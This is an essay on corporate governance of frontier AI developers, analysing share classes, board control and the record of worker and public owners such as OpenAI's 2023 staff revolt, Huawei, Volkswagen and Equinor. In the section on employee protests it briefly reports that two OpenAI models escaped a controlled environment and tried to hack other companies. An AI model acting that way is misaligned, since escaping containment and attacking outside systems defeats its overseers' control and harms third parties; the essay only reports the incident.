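AI can change a great deal in four years. OpenAI launched GPT-6 in September 2026 and had reached GPT-6.2 by the end of November. More than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code that September came from its model Claude. In June, Anthropic had warned that its systems might soon be able to improve themselves without human oversight, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*.

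The heads of both companies also talk about danger within years, not decades. In September Altman said that even a 10% risk of AI causing human extinction by the end of the decade was "unacceptable". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly.

If the most important decisions come before 2031, a yearly levy would give a fund at most a small minority stake by then, and a levy on profits might give it nothing. Only a large one-time transfer, or shares that pension funds already own, could provide many votes in time. OpenAI expects to use up another $40 billion in cash in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), so a levy on its profits would probably still collect nothing that year.

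A slow levy makes more sense if powerful AI takes longer to arrive, or if the companies that build it remain important long afterwards. Some of Anthropic's spending commitments run until 2045. A 2.5% levy that began in 2027 would give a fund more than a third of the company by then, provided that Anthropic issued few shares to anyone else. Anthropic's managers would know this from the start, and might listen to the fund's trustees well before the trustees had enough votes to force them to.

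## How much control shares carry at AI companies

A fund's trustees can force a developer to act only if their shares carry enough votes. A fund with a tenth of Microsoft's shares would have a tenth of the votes, but if a fund bought every Anthropic share offered to the public, the founders would still outvote it on most ballots with a single share.

### Anthropic

The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds Anthropic's only Class T share, which lets its trustees elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trust has five seats. In October 2026 the trustees included Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The trust is designed to keep trustees free of any financial interest in the company, according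 to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so no shareholder can buy a seat.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could at first elect one of the company's five directors, and later three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). By October 2026 it had four of seven seats, but one of the four had been empty since May, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The trust's directors therefore held three of the six filled seats. Because the chief executive could break a tie, management could win a split vote until the trustees filled the vacancy.

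The trustees have no authority over the company's strategy or daily management, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, and they cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. But Anthropic must warn them before it takes certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trustees could then ask their directors to stop the transfer.

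Anthropic's seven founders control Founder LLC, which holds the company's only Class F share. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors the trust does not elect. The founders decide by majority how to vote it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Each founder also has about 1.6% of the votes through personal shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so together they have about 61%. Issuing more shares to the public, or to a fund, does not reduce the 50.1%.

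The first draft of Anthropic's listing document left control with the trust, and a later draft introduced the Class F share, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). This change could have halved the voting power of a fund that had already negotiated its stake.

Neither power has a fixed end date. Class F lapses once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, while Class T can continue indefinitely. After Class F lapses, holders of the publicly traded Class A shares will elect the directors the trust does not choose. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will also split into three groups with three-year terms. If the board still has seven seats, a fund might be able to contest only one in a typical year.

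It is less clear who can overrule the trust. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who studied the structure before the listing, said a supermajority of investors could end the trust and remove its directors, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Harvard Law*. loops found no such power in the company's charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. After reading the October listing document, thezvi wrote that the founders could overrule the trust with the employees' help.

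If ending the trust requires the consent of a supermajority of investors, a fund with a large block of voting shares could protect the trust by refusing, but if the founders and employees can end it together, the fund's shares might give it no say.

The employees vote through Class E shares, which have no claim on profits, carry votes only on limited matters, and end when the Class F shares do. Employees receive them almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. This gives workers a collective vote without a worker fund, but employees who have pledged little get few votes, and contractors get none.

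### OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints every director of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the Foundation received about 26% of the company and a warrant for more shares. Microsoft ended up with about 27% but no right to appoint directors. If Microsoft bought no more shares, the $122 billion funding round of March 2026 would have cut its stake to about 23%. Issuing new shares does not reduce the Foundation's right to appoint the board.

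The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI considers it safe, a power Anthropic's trustees lack. But nearly every Foundation director also sits on OpenAI's board, so the people who would have to stop a release may already have approved the business plan that depends on it. Fried told Gioino that Sam Altman had selected the current board. Fried also thought that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general of Delaware and California to change the terms they negotiated in 2025 if those terms got in the way of a stock-market listing.

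Microsoft's influence over OpenAI comes largely from its role as a supplier. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, calls suppliers and employees who also have a stake in a developer's profits "superstakeholders". It argues that these superstakeholders push AI companies towards profit more effectively than ordinary shareholders do, because the companies cannot easily replace them. Its main evidence is the boardroom crisis of November 2023, when pressure from Microsoft and OpenAI's staff helped get Altman reinstated within days.

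OpenAI has since signed large contracts with other computing suppliers, so Microsoft should now be easier to resist. The argument is still a warning to anyone designing a fund, because a developer can ignore a shareholder with 10% of its stock more easily than a supplier that provides 10% of its chips.

### Founder control at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but controls about 61% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. Larry Page and Sergey Brin own roughly a tenth of Alphabet and hold a majority of its votes in the same way. Alphabet also lists a class of shares with no votes, so a fund that bought only those shares could own billions of dollars of Alphabet stock and have no vote.

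Elon Musk held about 42% of SpaceX and 79% of its votes in 2025, before the company absorbed xAI and went public. The Straits Times reports that the 2026 listing concentrated power with Musk, while Anthropic's structure spreads it among seven people.

Outside shareholders at these companies can warn the founder but cannot compel him to act. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety. Shareholders had raised the subject at its annual meetings for years, and Meta had resisted them. Zuckerberg would have had a stronger reason to listen if he had needed their votes to keep his job.

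### Ordinary voting at Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia

Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia give every ordinary share one vote, and shareholders elect the directors each year. None of the three companies has a controlling shareholder. Jeff Bezos owns less than a tenth of Amazon, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, owns less than 4% of Nvidia.

A fund can therefore get votes most easily at the companies that supply frontier developers with money, computing and chips. Those votes could be useful because a director at Nvidia, for example, could ask which customers receive scarce chips and on what conditions. But Nvidia would lose sales if it refused a customer that could buy elsewhere. Microsoft and Amazon also build their own models, but their large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic give their shareholders almost no control over those developers.

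The table compares the main holders' stakes with their voting rights. The OpenAI percentages are from October 2025, and the SpaceX percentages are from earlier that year.

| Company | Holder | Economic stake | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Founder LLC | None | 50.1% on general matters |
| Anthropic | Seven founders, personal shares | About 12% | About 11% |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects a majority of the board |
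| Anthropic | Amazon and Alphabet | Nearly 30% | Few or none |
| Anthropic | Other Class A holders | Roughly 40% | About 39% |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | About 26% | Appoints every director |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | About 27% | Appoints no directors |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 13% | About 61% |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Roughly 10% | More than half |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | About 42% | About 79% |
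| Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia | Any shareholder | Same as votes | One per share |

### What each size of stake could do

Suppose a fund runs a candidate against one of the board's candidates at a company with one vote per share, and the owners of 80% of the shares vote. To win, the fund's candidate needs the votes of just over 40% of all shares. A fund with 5% of the shares would need about 47% of the other votes, a fund with 10% would need about 43%, and a fund with 25% would need about 27%. A fund with half of the shares could win every seat alone.

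A 5% stake is enough to start such a contest. Many large US companies, including these three, let a shareholder who has held 3% for three years put a few board candidates on the company's own ballot. A new fund would have to wait three years or pay for its own campaign. Some companies also let holders of 10% to 25% of the shares call a special meeting, so a fund would not have to wait for the next annual meeting.

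Larger stakes can block changes. Some charters require approval from two-thirds of all shares for certain decisions. If only 80% of shares vote, a fund with more than about 13% of all shares can defeat the measure by itself. A merger that needs a majority of all shares is harder to stop, because at the same turnout a fund with 25% would need the owners of another 5% to join it.

A fund that tried to buy 25% of a company might face a poison pill, which lets all other shareholders buy new shares at a discount when one investor passes a limit set by the board. Pension funds that agreed to vote together could also trigger the pill, because companies often count such a group as one investor. A fund that received its shares under a law or with the board's agreement could avoid it.

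A fund with half of the shares could usually also change the bylaws without the board's consent. Delaware courts allow shareholders to use bylaws to set how a board makes decisions, but not to dictate the decisions. For example, a bylaw requiring directors to read a safety report before every major release would probably be valid, but one banning a particular release probably would not.

The same stakes give much less control elsewhere. Half of Meta's one-vote shares would carry about a fifth of the total votes, and half of Anthropic's Class A shares would carry a quarter. Financial Express' figures imply about 7.4 billion Class A shares, so half of them would cost about $470 billion at the December price.

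| Share of ordinary stock | Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia | Meta, Alphabet, SpaceX | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Nominate directors, with many allies needed to win | Propose and publicise, nothing binding | 2.5% of general votes, nothing binding | Elect nobody |
| 10% | Possibly call a special meeting | Nothing binding | 5% of general votes, nothing binding | Elect nobody |
| 25% | Block a two-thirds vote, often win a seat | Nothing binding | 12.5% of general votes, nothing binding | Elect nobody |
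| 50% | Elect the whole board | Block some changes to its own class of shares | 25% of general votes, with the same power to block | Elect nobody, but perhaps block some changes |

The blocking power in the bottom row comes from a Delaware rule that gives a class of shares its own vote on charter changes that would harm its special rights. Texas, where SpaceX has its charter, has a similar rule. These rules protect rights the class already has, but they would not help a fund stop a model.

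If most of Anthropic's founders cannot agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes follow the split among Class A votes. A fund with half of the Class A shares could then decide almost any general question. Counting on this would be unwise, because the founders have stayed together since they started the company.

### Terms that would give a fund more power

A law or a contract could give a fund more influence than ordinary shares carry. The simplest option that Bearer-Friend and Polcz considered is a mirrored structure, in which the fund would receive the same mix of share classes as existing owners. A mirrored stake of 20% at Meta would cut Zuckerberg's votes from 61% to just under 49%. At Alphabet, if the founders have 52% of the votes, a mirrored stake of 5% would end their majority. They would remain by far the largest bloc, but other shareholders could outvote them by acting together.

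Senator Sanders's bill would give the fund as many new shares of each class as already exist. Read literally, the bill would require Anthropic to issue a second Class F share and a second Class T share. The fund would get half of the founders' 50.1% and an equal say with the trust over most board seats. If the fund and the trust disagreed, neither could elect those directors alone, and the existing ones would probably stay.

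Existing owners would give up less by guaranteeing a fund a board seat. One director in seven cannot win a vote alone, but could have more influence on a small committee. Anthropic's safety and risk committee had two members when the company filed to list, so a fund's director would have been one of three. At present, a fund could not expect much help from the committee that picks board candidates. Because the trust elects most directors, stock-exchange rules do not require Anthropic to keep that committee independent, and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on it.

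The US government holds a golden share in U.S. Steel, a single share that lets it veto specified decisions. It obtained the share in June 2025, when it allowed the Japanese company Nippon Steel to buy U.S. Steel. Nippon owns all the ordinary shares but still needs the president's consent to move the headquarters from Pittsburgh, transfer production or jobs abroad, or cut the investment it promised. The government can also appoint one director.

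A golden share in a frontier developer could require the company to get the holder's consent before weakening its safety policy or releasing a model that had failed an agreed test. Later share issues would not dilute this veto. But the holder could use it only to block actions, and could not make the company hire more safety researchers, for example.

Developers could hardly object that the new share's legal form is too unusual, since Class T and Class F are also single shares with special powers and no claim on profits. The dispute would be over who held it, because at U.S. Steel the president holds the veto.

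Fried and Idan Reiter warn that such powers can backfire. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a group of independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors refused to renew the licence of Ben & Jerry's Israeli partner. Seven US states sold almost $1 billion of Unilever investments, and Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion over the following months. Part of that fall probably had other causes, including an unpopular bid for a division of the drug company GSK. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream, which the directors had tried to prevent.

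The directors could refuse a renewal, but they failed to stop their parent company from handing over the rights. A golden share in an AI developer would have to cover similar ways around a veto, such as licensing a blocked model to another company that then released it.

A fund could also bargain for information. Microsoft had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and investors in private companies often negotiate for regular reports. A contract could entitle a fund to safety test results before a release and to prompt notice of serious accidents, neither of which ordinary inspection rights would provide. An investor who learns such secrets about a listed company generally may not trade its shares until they become public, which is a serious drawback for a pension fund that may need to sell, but not for a fund whose shares are locked anyway.

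### Which decisions reach the board

Even a fund that elected directors would influence only the decisions that reach the board. Executives normally decide on releases at Anthropic and OpenAI, as they generally do at large technology companies.

Boards normally approve mergers, major fundraising and the largest contracts, and these decisions can affect safety more than they appear to. Anthropic, for example, will need new products that sell well to pay for its computing contracts. A director who persuaded the board to sign a smaller computing contract might reduce the pressure to release models quickly, long before there was a dispute over releasing any particular model.

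Directors' legal duties leave plenty of room for caution. At an ordinary company, they may delay a model if they honestly believe the delay serves the company in the long run, for example by avoiding lawsuits or a loss of customers' trust. Their legal position would be weaker if they said the delay would only cost shareholders money and they had chosen it purely to benefit people outside the company.

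Directors must also make a real effort to monitor the main dangers of their business. In 2021 a Delaware court allowed shareholders to sue Boeing's directors for failing to oversee aircraft safety before two crashes that killed 346 people. The case settled for $237.5 million. Shareholders could bring a similar claim against an AI developer's directors who never asked for safety results, but it would be much harder to sue directors who read the results and then made a bad decision.

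Directors of Anthropic and OpenAI may openly weigh public safety against profit because both companies are public benefit corporations. Anthropic defines its public benefit as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, and it warns investors that this purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit.

Public benefit corporation law lets directors be cautious but seldom requires it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that employees, customers and the public cannot sue over how directors balance profit against other interests. A company can also give up its public benefit status, as xAI did in 2024.

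Under terms that the attorneys general negotiated, OpenAI's directors must put the company's mission ahead of shareholders' profits when they decide questions of safety and security. A director nominated by a fund would therefore have legal support for postponing a dangerous model, but the fund would first have to persuade the OpenAI Foundation to appoint them.

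## How worker and public owners have behaved

Norway's wealth fund and other public investors own small stakes in frontier developers, but none has had enough votes to steer a developer, and no frontier developer has a worker fund. Most of the evidence therefore comes from arrangements that partly resemble worker or public funds. At OpenAI, employees with valuable shares overturned their board's decision. Elsewhere, a trade union committee owns almost all of Huawei on paper, German workers elect company directors, and the Norwegian state owns most of an oil company.

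### OpenAI's staff against its board

On November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The four directors who made the decision were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board. The directors also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman of the board, and he quit the company the same day.

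The three outside directors held no shares in OpenAI, and their legal duty was to the nonprofit's mission of developing AI that benefits everyone. Many supporters of a public fund would like AI developers to have directors like these.

The dismissal came as investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from employees and other holders at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The firing put the sale in jeopardy, according to a report carried by Business Today (2023). The investors planned to spend up to $1 billion and possibly more. Split evenly among about 770 employees, $1 billion would have come to about $1.3 million each, though outside holders could also sell and some employees had far more shares than others.

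In 2023, about 745 OpenAI employees signed a letter saying they might leave for a new Microsoft subsidiary under Altman and Brockman unless every director resigned. Microsoft had promised all of them jobs, so they risked little by leaving. The letter, reproduced in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, also accused the directors of telling managers that destroying the company "would be consistent with the mission". The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reports that investors sided with the employees and explored legal action, while the directors prepared to test whether employees would really quit.

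The board gave in late on Tuesday, and Altman and Brockman returned. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair of a new board that also included the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only director to keep a seat. Axios' *OpenAI formalizes Sam Altman's return, gives Microsoft non-voting board seat* (2023) reported that the departing directors secured an independent investigation into Altman's conduct. The Information's *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* reported that the share sale was back on within a day. Altman told the staff that OpenAI had not lost a single employee.

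The board had not tried to stop a dangerous model, so this was not simply a case of employees choosing money over safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired, interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the directors had lost trust in Altman and were not acting on concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that they had rushed the decision and given Altman no chance to respond.

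Testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests that the dispute had more to do with safety than that summary implies. Toner described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and "resistance of board oversight" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). As an example, McCauley said Altman had wrongly claimed that OpenAI's lawyers had excused the GPT-4 Turbo model from an internal safety review before its launch in India. The jury decided in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, so it never ruled on whether this testimony was true.

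The crisis does show that a board's legal powers may give it little real control. The directors had the legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, but three of the four lost their seats within five days. A fund that elected a majority of a developer's directors could face the same problem if those directors removed a popular leader. It is less clear whether staff would revolt over a delayed release, which would threaten their shares much less than the possible collapse of the company.

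### What shares do to employees' incentives

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains the revolt by the way OpenAI paid its staff. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined "amoral drift" to describe the tendency of listed companies to abandon social commitments under market pressure. They had shareholders in mind, but the Harvard chapter applies the idea to superstakeholders, in this case OpenAI's staff and Microsoft.

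Someone who earns only a salary has a reason to be careful, since they could lose their job in a disaster but may gain nothing extra from a success. Suppose a risky release has a 90% chance of raising a company's value by half and a 10% chance of destroying it. An engineer with no shares would risk unemployment for no reward, while one with $2 million in shares would gain $700,000 on average. If rival developers would hire that second engineer the next morning, losing the job would also matter little.

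This problem is difficult to avoid because startups lack the cash to compete for people with scarce skills, so they pay in shares. When OpenAI's delayed share sale closed in February 2024, it valued the company at about $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. While Altman was gone, some investors had considered marking their shares down to zero. Sutskever testified in 2026 that his stake was worth about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

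The chapter presents its account of what happened inside OpenAI as speculation, and some people who signed the letter have given other reasons. Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman, said he signed to keep the company from being destroyed. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher, feared that her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety, according to *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*. McCauley testified in a deposition described by Piedmont Exedra that Altman and Brockman were also reportedly phoning employees to say there had been an "evil coup".

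These motives are hard to separate by checking whether employees with more shares were more likely to sign, because more than 95% of the staff signed, leaving almost no non-signers for comparison. The superstakeholder argument plausibly explains why so many employees joined the revolt, but so does a shared belief that the company was about to fall apart.

The outcome was probably bad for safety, whatever people intended. Campbell thought the new directors had less experience with safety than those they replaced. OpenAI later dissolved both of its long-term safety teams, and about half of Campbell's team left the company.

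*Amoral Drift* suggests giving employees more shares if a developer meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. Whoever measured safety would then control a lot of pay, so the chapter favors using an outside body like Anthropic's trust instead of the board. A fund's trustees could also do it. But such awards usually run for three years, and a researcher's work might cause harm a decade later.

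Developers could also issue special bonds and pay staff in cash instead of shares. With one kind of bond, the company would not have to repay the money if it met its social goals. Another kind would turn into shares if the company abandoned its mission, diluting the stakes of everyone who had pushed for the change. According to the chapter, probably too few investors would buy these bonds. A public fund might buy them, since it could accept a lower return in exchange for some influence.

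A collective worker fund that pays no individual dividends would not create new superstakeholders, but it would leave the existing ones in place. At a frontier developer, they would probably choose the fund's trustees.

### Employees who protest

Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 essay by a venture capitalist, gives a much more hopeful account of AI staff. It also starts from the scarcity of people who can push a model beyond the state of the art. The best earn $5 million a year or more, and losing them could be fatal to a developer. The essay argues that these employees hear more criticism than their bosses and have less reason to maximise the share price. It recommends that they use their power to demand works councils or a board seat.

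One of the essay's examples of employee power is the staff revolt that brought Sam Altman back to OpenAI. A developer listens to its staff because skilled workers are scarce, but we can't predict from this what they will ask for. Their scarcity may not last, now that Anthropic's model writes most of the company's code.

Since 2025, employees who have spoken up have mostly asked for restraint. In April 2025, nine former OpenAI employees and more than 20 other experts sent a letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to keep the company under its nonprofit's control, Fortune reported. The attorneys general had power over OpenAI that the signers lacked. The next month OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in charge, and the attorneys general went on to negotiate the terms of the restructuring.

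Under OpenAI's past exit agreements, departing employees could lose all the shares they had already earned if they criticized the company, as Warren and Trahan, two members of Congress, complained in a 2024 letter to Altman. OpenAI dropped the terms after they became public. An employer could not make this threat with shares in a collective fund, because no individual employee would own them.

The largest protests of early 2026 concerned the military. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance* reports that nearly 50 OpenAI employees and 175 Google employees signed an open letter urging their own companies to refuse the same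 uses. Clubic's *Des centaines d'ingénieurs chez Google et OpenAI s'unissent pour bloquer l'utilisation militaire* reports that the number of signatories later approached 1,000. OpenAI then signed its own Pentagon deal, which officially keeps similar limits, though Clubic questions how well they would survive a change in the law.

Fortune (2026) reported that in April more than 600 Google employees, including directors and vice presidents, asked the company to refuse classified military work. Google's staff had won a similar dispute in 2018, when thousands protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract expire and published a set of AI principles, which included a pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. It removed that pledge in February 2025, and the employees had no vote on the change.

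In July 2026, more than 1,000 people at AI and technology companies asked the US government to slow development so that safety measures could catch up, according to ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) and WFTV's *Tech industry workers urge U.S. government to slow pace of A.I. development* (2026). OpenAI had recently disclosed that two of its models had escaped a controlled environment and tried to hack other companies. An employee who owns shares can sign such a letter more comfortably than one asking only their own employer to stop, because the company won't lose customers to a rival if everyone is delayed.

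The petition *Pacing the Frontier* gathered 394 signatures at OpenAI, or roughly 9% of its approximately 4,500 employees, compared with the 95% who supported Altman in 2023. The comparison is a little unfair because everyone's job seemed to depend on the outcome in 2023, whereas signing the petition meant taking a side on a disputed policy question.

The risk of being fired also limits how far employees can speak up. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says the firings made their former colleagues afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI says the three researchers broke its rules on sensitive information and denies firing them for speaking out. A worker fund could give employees a safer way to object through elected trustees. Trustees who also worked for the developer would need legal protection from dismissal,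 as members of German works councils have.

### What Huawei's employees own

Huawei, which makes AI chips and the Pangu family of models, describes itself as wholly owned by its employees. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, holds about 1% of the parent company, and a trade union committee holds the rest. Nearly 97,000 people were in the employee share scheme at the end of 2018. On paper, this ownership structure is the closest that any AI developer has to a worker fund.

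In *Who Owns Huawei?* (2019), the economist Christopher Balding and Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law, examined what Huawei's employees own. Employees buy "virtual shares", which are contracts that entitle them to part of the profits and of any rise in value. They cannot sell these to anyone else and generally have to give them up when they leave. The union committee holds the real shares, and members of a Chinese union have no claim on the union's property.

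Balding and Clarke therefore concluded that the employees do not own Huawei in any ordinary sense. They also noted that Chinese unions answer to a national federation under Communist Party control. They argued that if Huawei's union works like the others, the company could be considered effectively state-owned.

Huawei rejected this within days. It said that the union plays no part in running the business and that the committee is only a legal vehicle, needed because Chinese law limits how many shareholders a company of its type can register. Huawei says employees with virtual shares get one vote per share and elect a commission of 115 representatives, which elects the board.

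Both descriptions could be largely accurate. Employees may well vote under the company's internal rules without having an owner's legal rights, which would leave them with little protection if the rules changed. Ren also has a veto over important decisions. Balding and Clarke's suggestion of state ownership has less support because it depends on how the committee operates in practice, and they had little evidence about that.

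There is little public evidence on whether such owners restrain their companies. In 2020 the research firm IPVM published a report of a 2018 Huawei test of face-recognition software that could raise an alarm when a camera detected a member of China's Uyghur minority. Huawei said it was only a test. A communications executive at its Danish office resigned over the matter. Outsiders do not know whether employee representatives discussed the test, and in China the representatives might not have felt free to object.

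Huawei's behaviour is a poor guide to how an American worker fund would use its votes, because the fund would operate under very different laws. Huawei's structure is more useful, as a warning that a law creating such a fund should state that trustees hold the real shares for the members and give members a right to enforce this in court.

### Worker directors in Germany

Germany provides far better evidence of what happens when workers choose directors. At companies with more than 500 employees, workers elect a third of the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. At companies with more than 2,000, they elect half, but the chair, who normally comes from the shareholders' side, can break a tie.

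Companies with worker directors tend to be large and old, so comparing them with other companies can be misleading. *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, avoids this problem by using a 1994 German reform. Until then, even small stock corporations generally had to give workers a third of the board seats. The reform exempted small corporations founded after August 10 of that year, but most older ones had to keep their worker directors. The paper compares corporations founded shortly before that date with those founded shortly after. It also examines limited liability companies founded in the same years, which the reform did not affect, in case something else had changed in 1994.

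The study found no effect on wages, and workers did not receive a larger share of the company's income. Companies with worker directors invested no less and, if anything, built up more capital, which contradicts the old fear that owners will stop investing once workers have a say. The investment finding is reassuring for a frontier developer that needs data centres, but the wage and income findings suggest that giving workers a third of board seats changed very little about how income was divided.

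Later studies reached similar conclusions. *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022), a research review by Jäger, Shakked Noy and Schoefer, found effects that were zero or small and positive. One explanation it offers is that the laws give workers little real authority. *Voice at Work*, by Jarkko Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, found that a 1991 Finnish law on worker representation slightly raised productivity, apparently because managers and staff shared more information. In Norway, companies with worker directors pay better, but Christine Blandhol and colleagues attributed this to the companies' size and unions.

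Almost all of these studies measure pay, investment or productivity, but the important question for AI safety is whether worker directors protect people outside the company. Robert Scholz and Sigurt Vitols came closer to answering this in a 2019 study of German companies, which found that those with stronger worker representation were more likely to set targets for cutting emissions. The companies may have differed in other ways, so the study cannot prove that worker directors were responsible.

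Worker and public representatives together hold a majority on Volkswagen's supervisory board. Workers fill ten of the 20 seats, and the state of Lower Saxony, which has 20% of the shareholder votes, fills two more. Yet for years the company fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests, until American regulators exposed it in 2015. The supervisory board said it had not known. In 2024, by contrast, when managers threatened to close German factories, the workers' side fought hard and won a deal that avoided immediate closures.

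Factory closures hurt Volkswagen's workers, who elect half of its board, but the exhaust fumes mostly hurt other people. The workers' directors also could not miss a plan to close a factory, whereas engineers could hide a few lines of code. Like the code, a dangerous capability in an AI model would be easier for directors to miss than a plan to close a factory.

### Norway and its oil

Nathan Sanders and Schneier treat Norway as proof that public owners do not restrain companies. The wealth fund they blame invests only abroad, so the state's own 67% stake in the oil company Equinor is a better test.

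Norway's direct stake in Equinor fits much of their argument. The state wants the highest possible return from the company over time, within what it considers sustainable limits. It has repeatedly voted with management against climate proposals from small shareholders. In February 2025 Equinor roughly halved its planned spending on renewable and low-carbon energy and said it would produce more oil and gas. The state holds two-thirds of the votes and could have replaced the board, but did not.

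But shares are only a small part of the Norwegian government's dependence on oil. It taxes petroleum profits at 78%, so if Equinor's profit on Norwegian oil fell by $1 billion, the government would lose $780 million in tax and about $147 million from its 67% share of the remaining loss. Even if it sold every share, it would still have a powerful interest in drilling. In the United States, a 50% stake in an AI developer would almost triple what the government loses when the developer's profits fall. A large stake may therefore change an American government's incentives more than the Equinor stake changes Norway's.

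Norway has also restrained its own company, but through law rather than as a shareholder. In 1991 it introduced a carbon tax that covered offshore oil and gas. Equinor, then called Statoil, began burying about a million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year under the seabed at the Sleipner gas field in 1996 to avoid paying the tax there. The state imposed the tax despite its majority stake, and there is little sign that its votes as a shareholder would have had the same effect.

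Norway's wealth fund owns small stakes in thousands of foreign companies, including just over 1% of Exxon. When Exxon sued two investors in 2024 to keep their climate proposal off the ballot, the fund voted against the company's lead independent director, who kept his seat with about 87% of the vote. In 2019 Norway decided that the fund should sell its shares in companies that only explore for and produce oil. The reason was financial, as the country already depended too much on the oil price.

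Nathan Sanders and Schneier also say that American public pension funds let their duty to earn returns override any wish to use their shares in the public interest. The low support for AI proposals at the large technology companies is consistent with their claim, although Norway's fund, which also seeks returns, backed several of the proposals.

### Which conditions go with restraint

The table shows how these owners differ. The cases are too few and differ in too many ways to show that any single condition causes restraint.

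| Owner or board | Who chooses its representatives | Personal gain from the company | Other holdings | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | The board itself | None for the outside directors | Not relevant | Dismissed the chief executive, then gave way |
| OpenAI's staff, 2023 | No formal representatives | Often very large | Often few by comparison | Forced the board out |
| Huawei's employees | Employees, with a founder's veto | A share of profits | Often few by comparison | Unknown |
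| Volkswagen's worker directors | Employees and unions | Jobs and pay | Not relevant | Defended factories, missed the emissions fraud |
| Norwegian state at Equinor | Government ministers | None for officials | Oil taxes and fields | Supported more oil and gas |
| Norway's wealth fund | The central bank | None for most staff | Thousands of companies | Opposed some boards and was usually outvoted |

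Keeping trustees' own money out of the company seems wise. OpenAI's outside directors made a decision that could have cost investors billions, which would have been much harder for directors who owned shares. Yet Norway's ministers do not profit personally from Equinor either, and they still ask it for high returns because that is their policy. A fund that wanted its trustees to care about safety would have to include safety in their duties and specify how much profit they may give up for it.

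Representatives mainly protect the people who choose them. This is encouraging if call-centre workers or citizens elect some of the trustees, but worrying if only a developer's own staff do. None of these owners gave votes to outsiders whom the company might harm, so supporters of a fund that does are making a reasonable guess that its trustees would protect those outsiders.

Spreading investments widely also seems to help. Norway's wealth fund is the only owner in the table that regularly votes against managers over harm to other people. However, it risks little by doing so, since a holder of 1% seldom decides a vote. Norway was more hesitant when it had more to lose. In November 2025 its parliament paused new ethical exclusions from the fund, partly because the rules might have forced the fund to sell its shares in companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet. Even a fund that owns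 shares in thousands of companies can depend heavily on a few that build AI.

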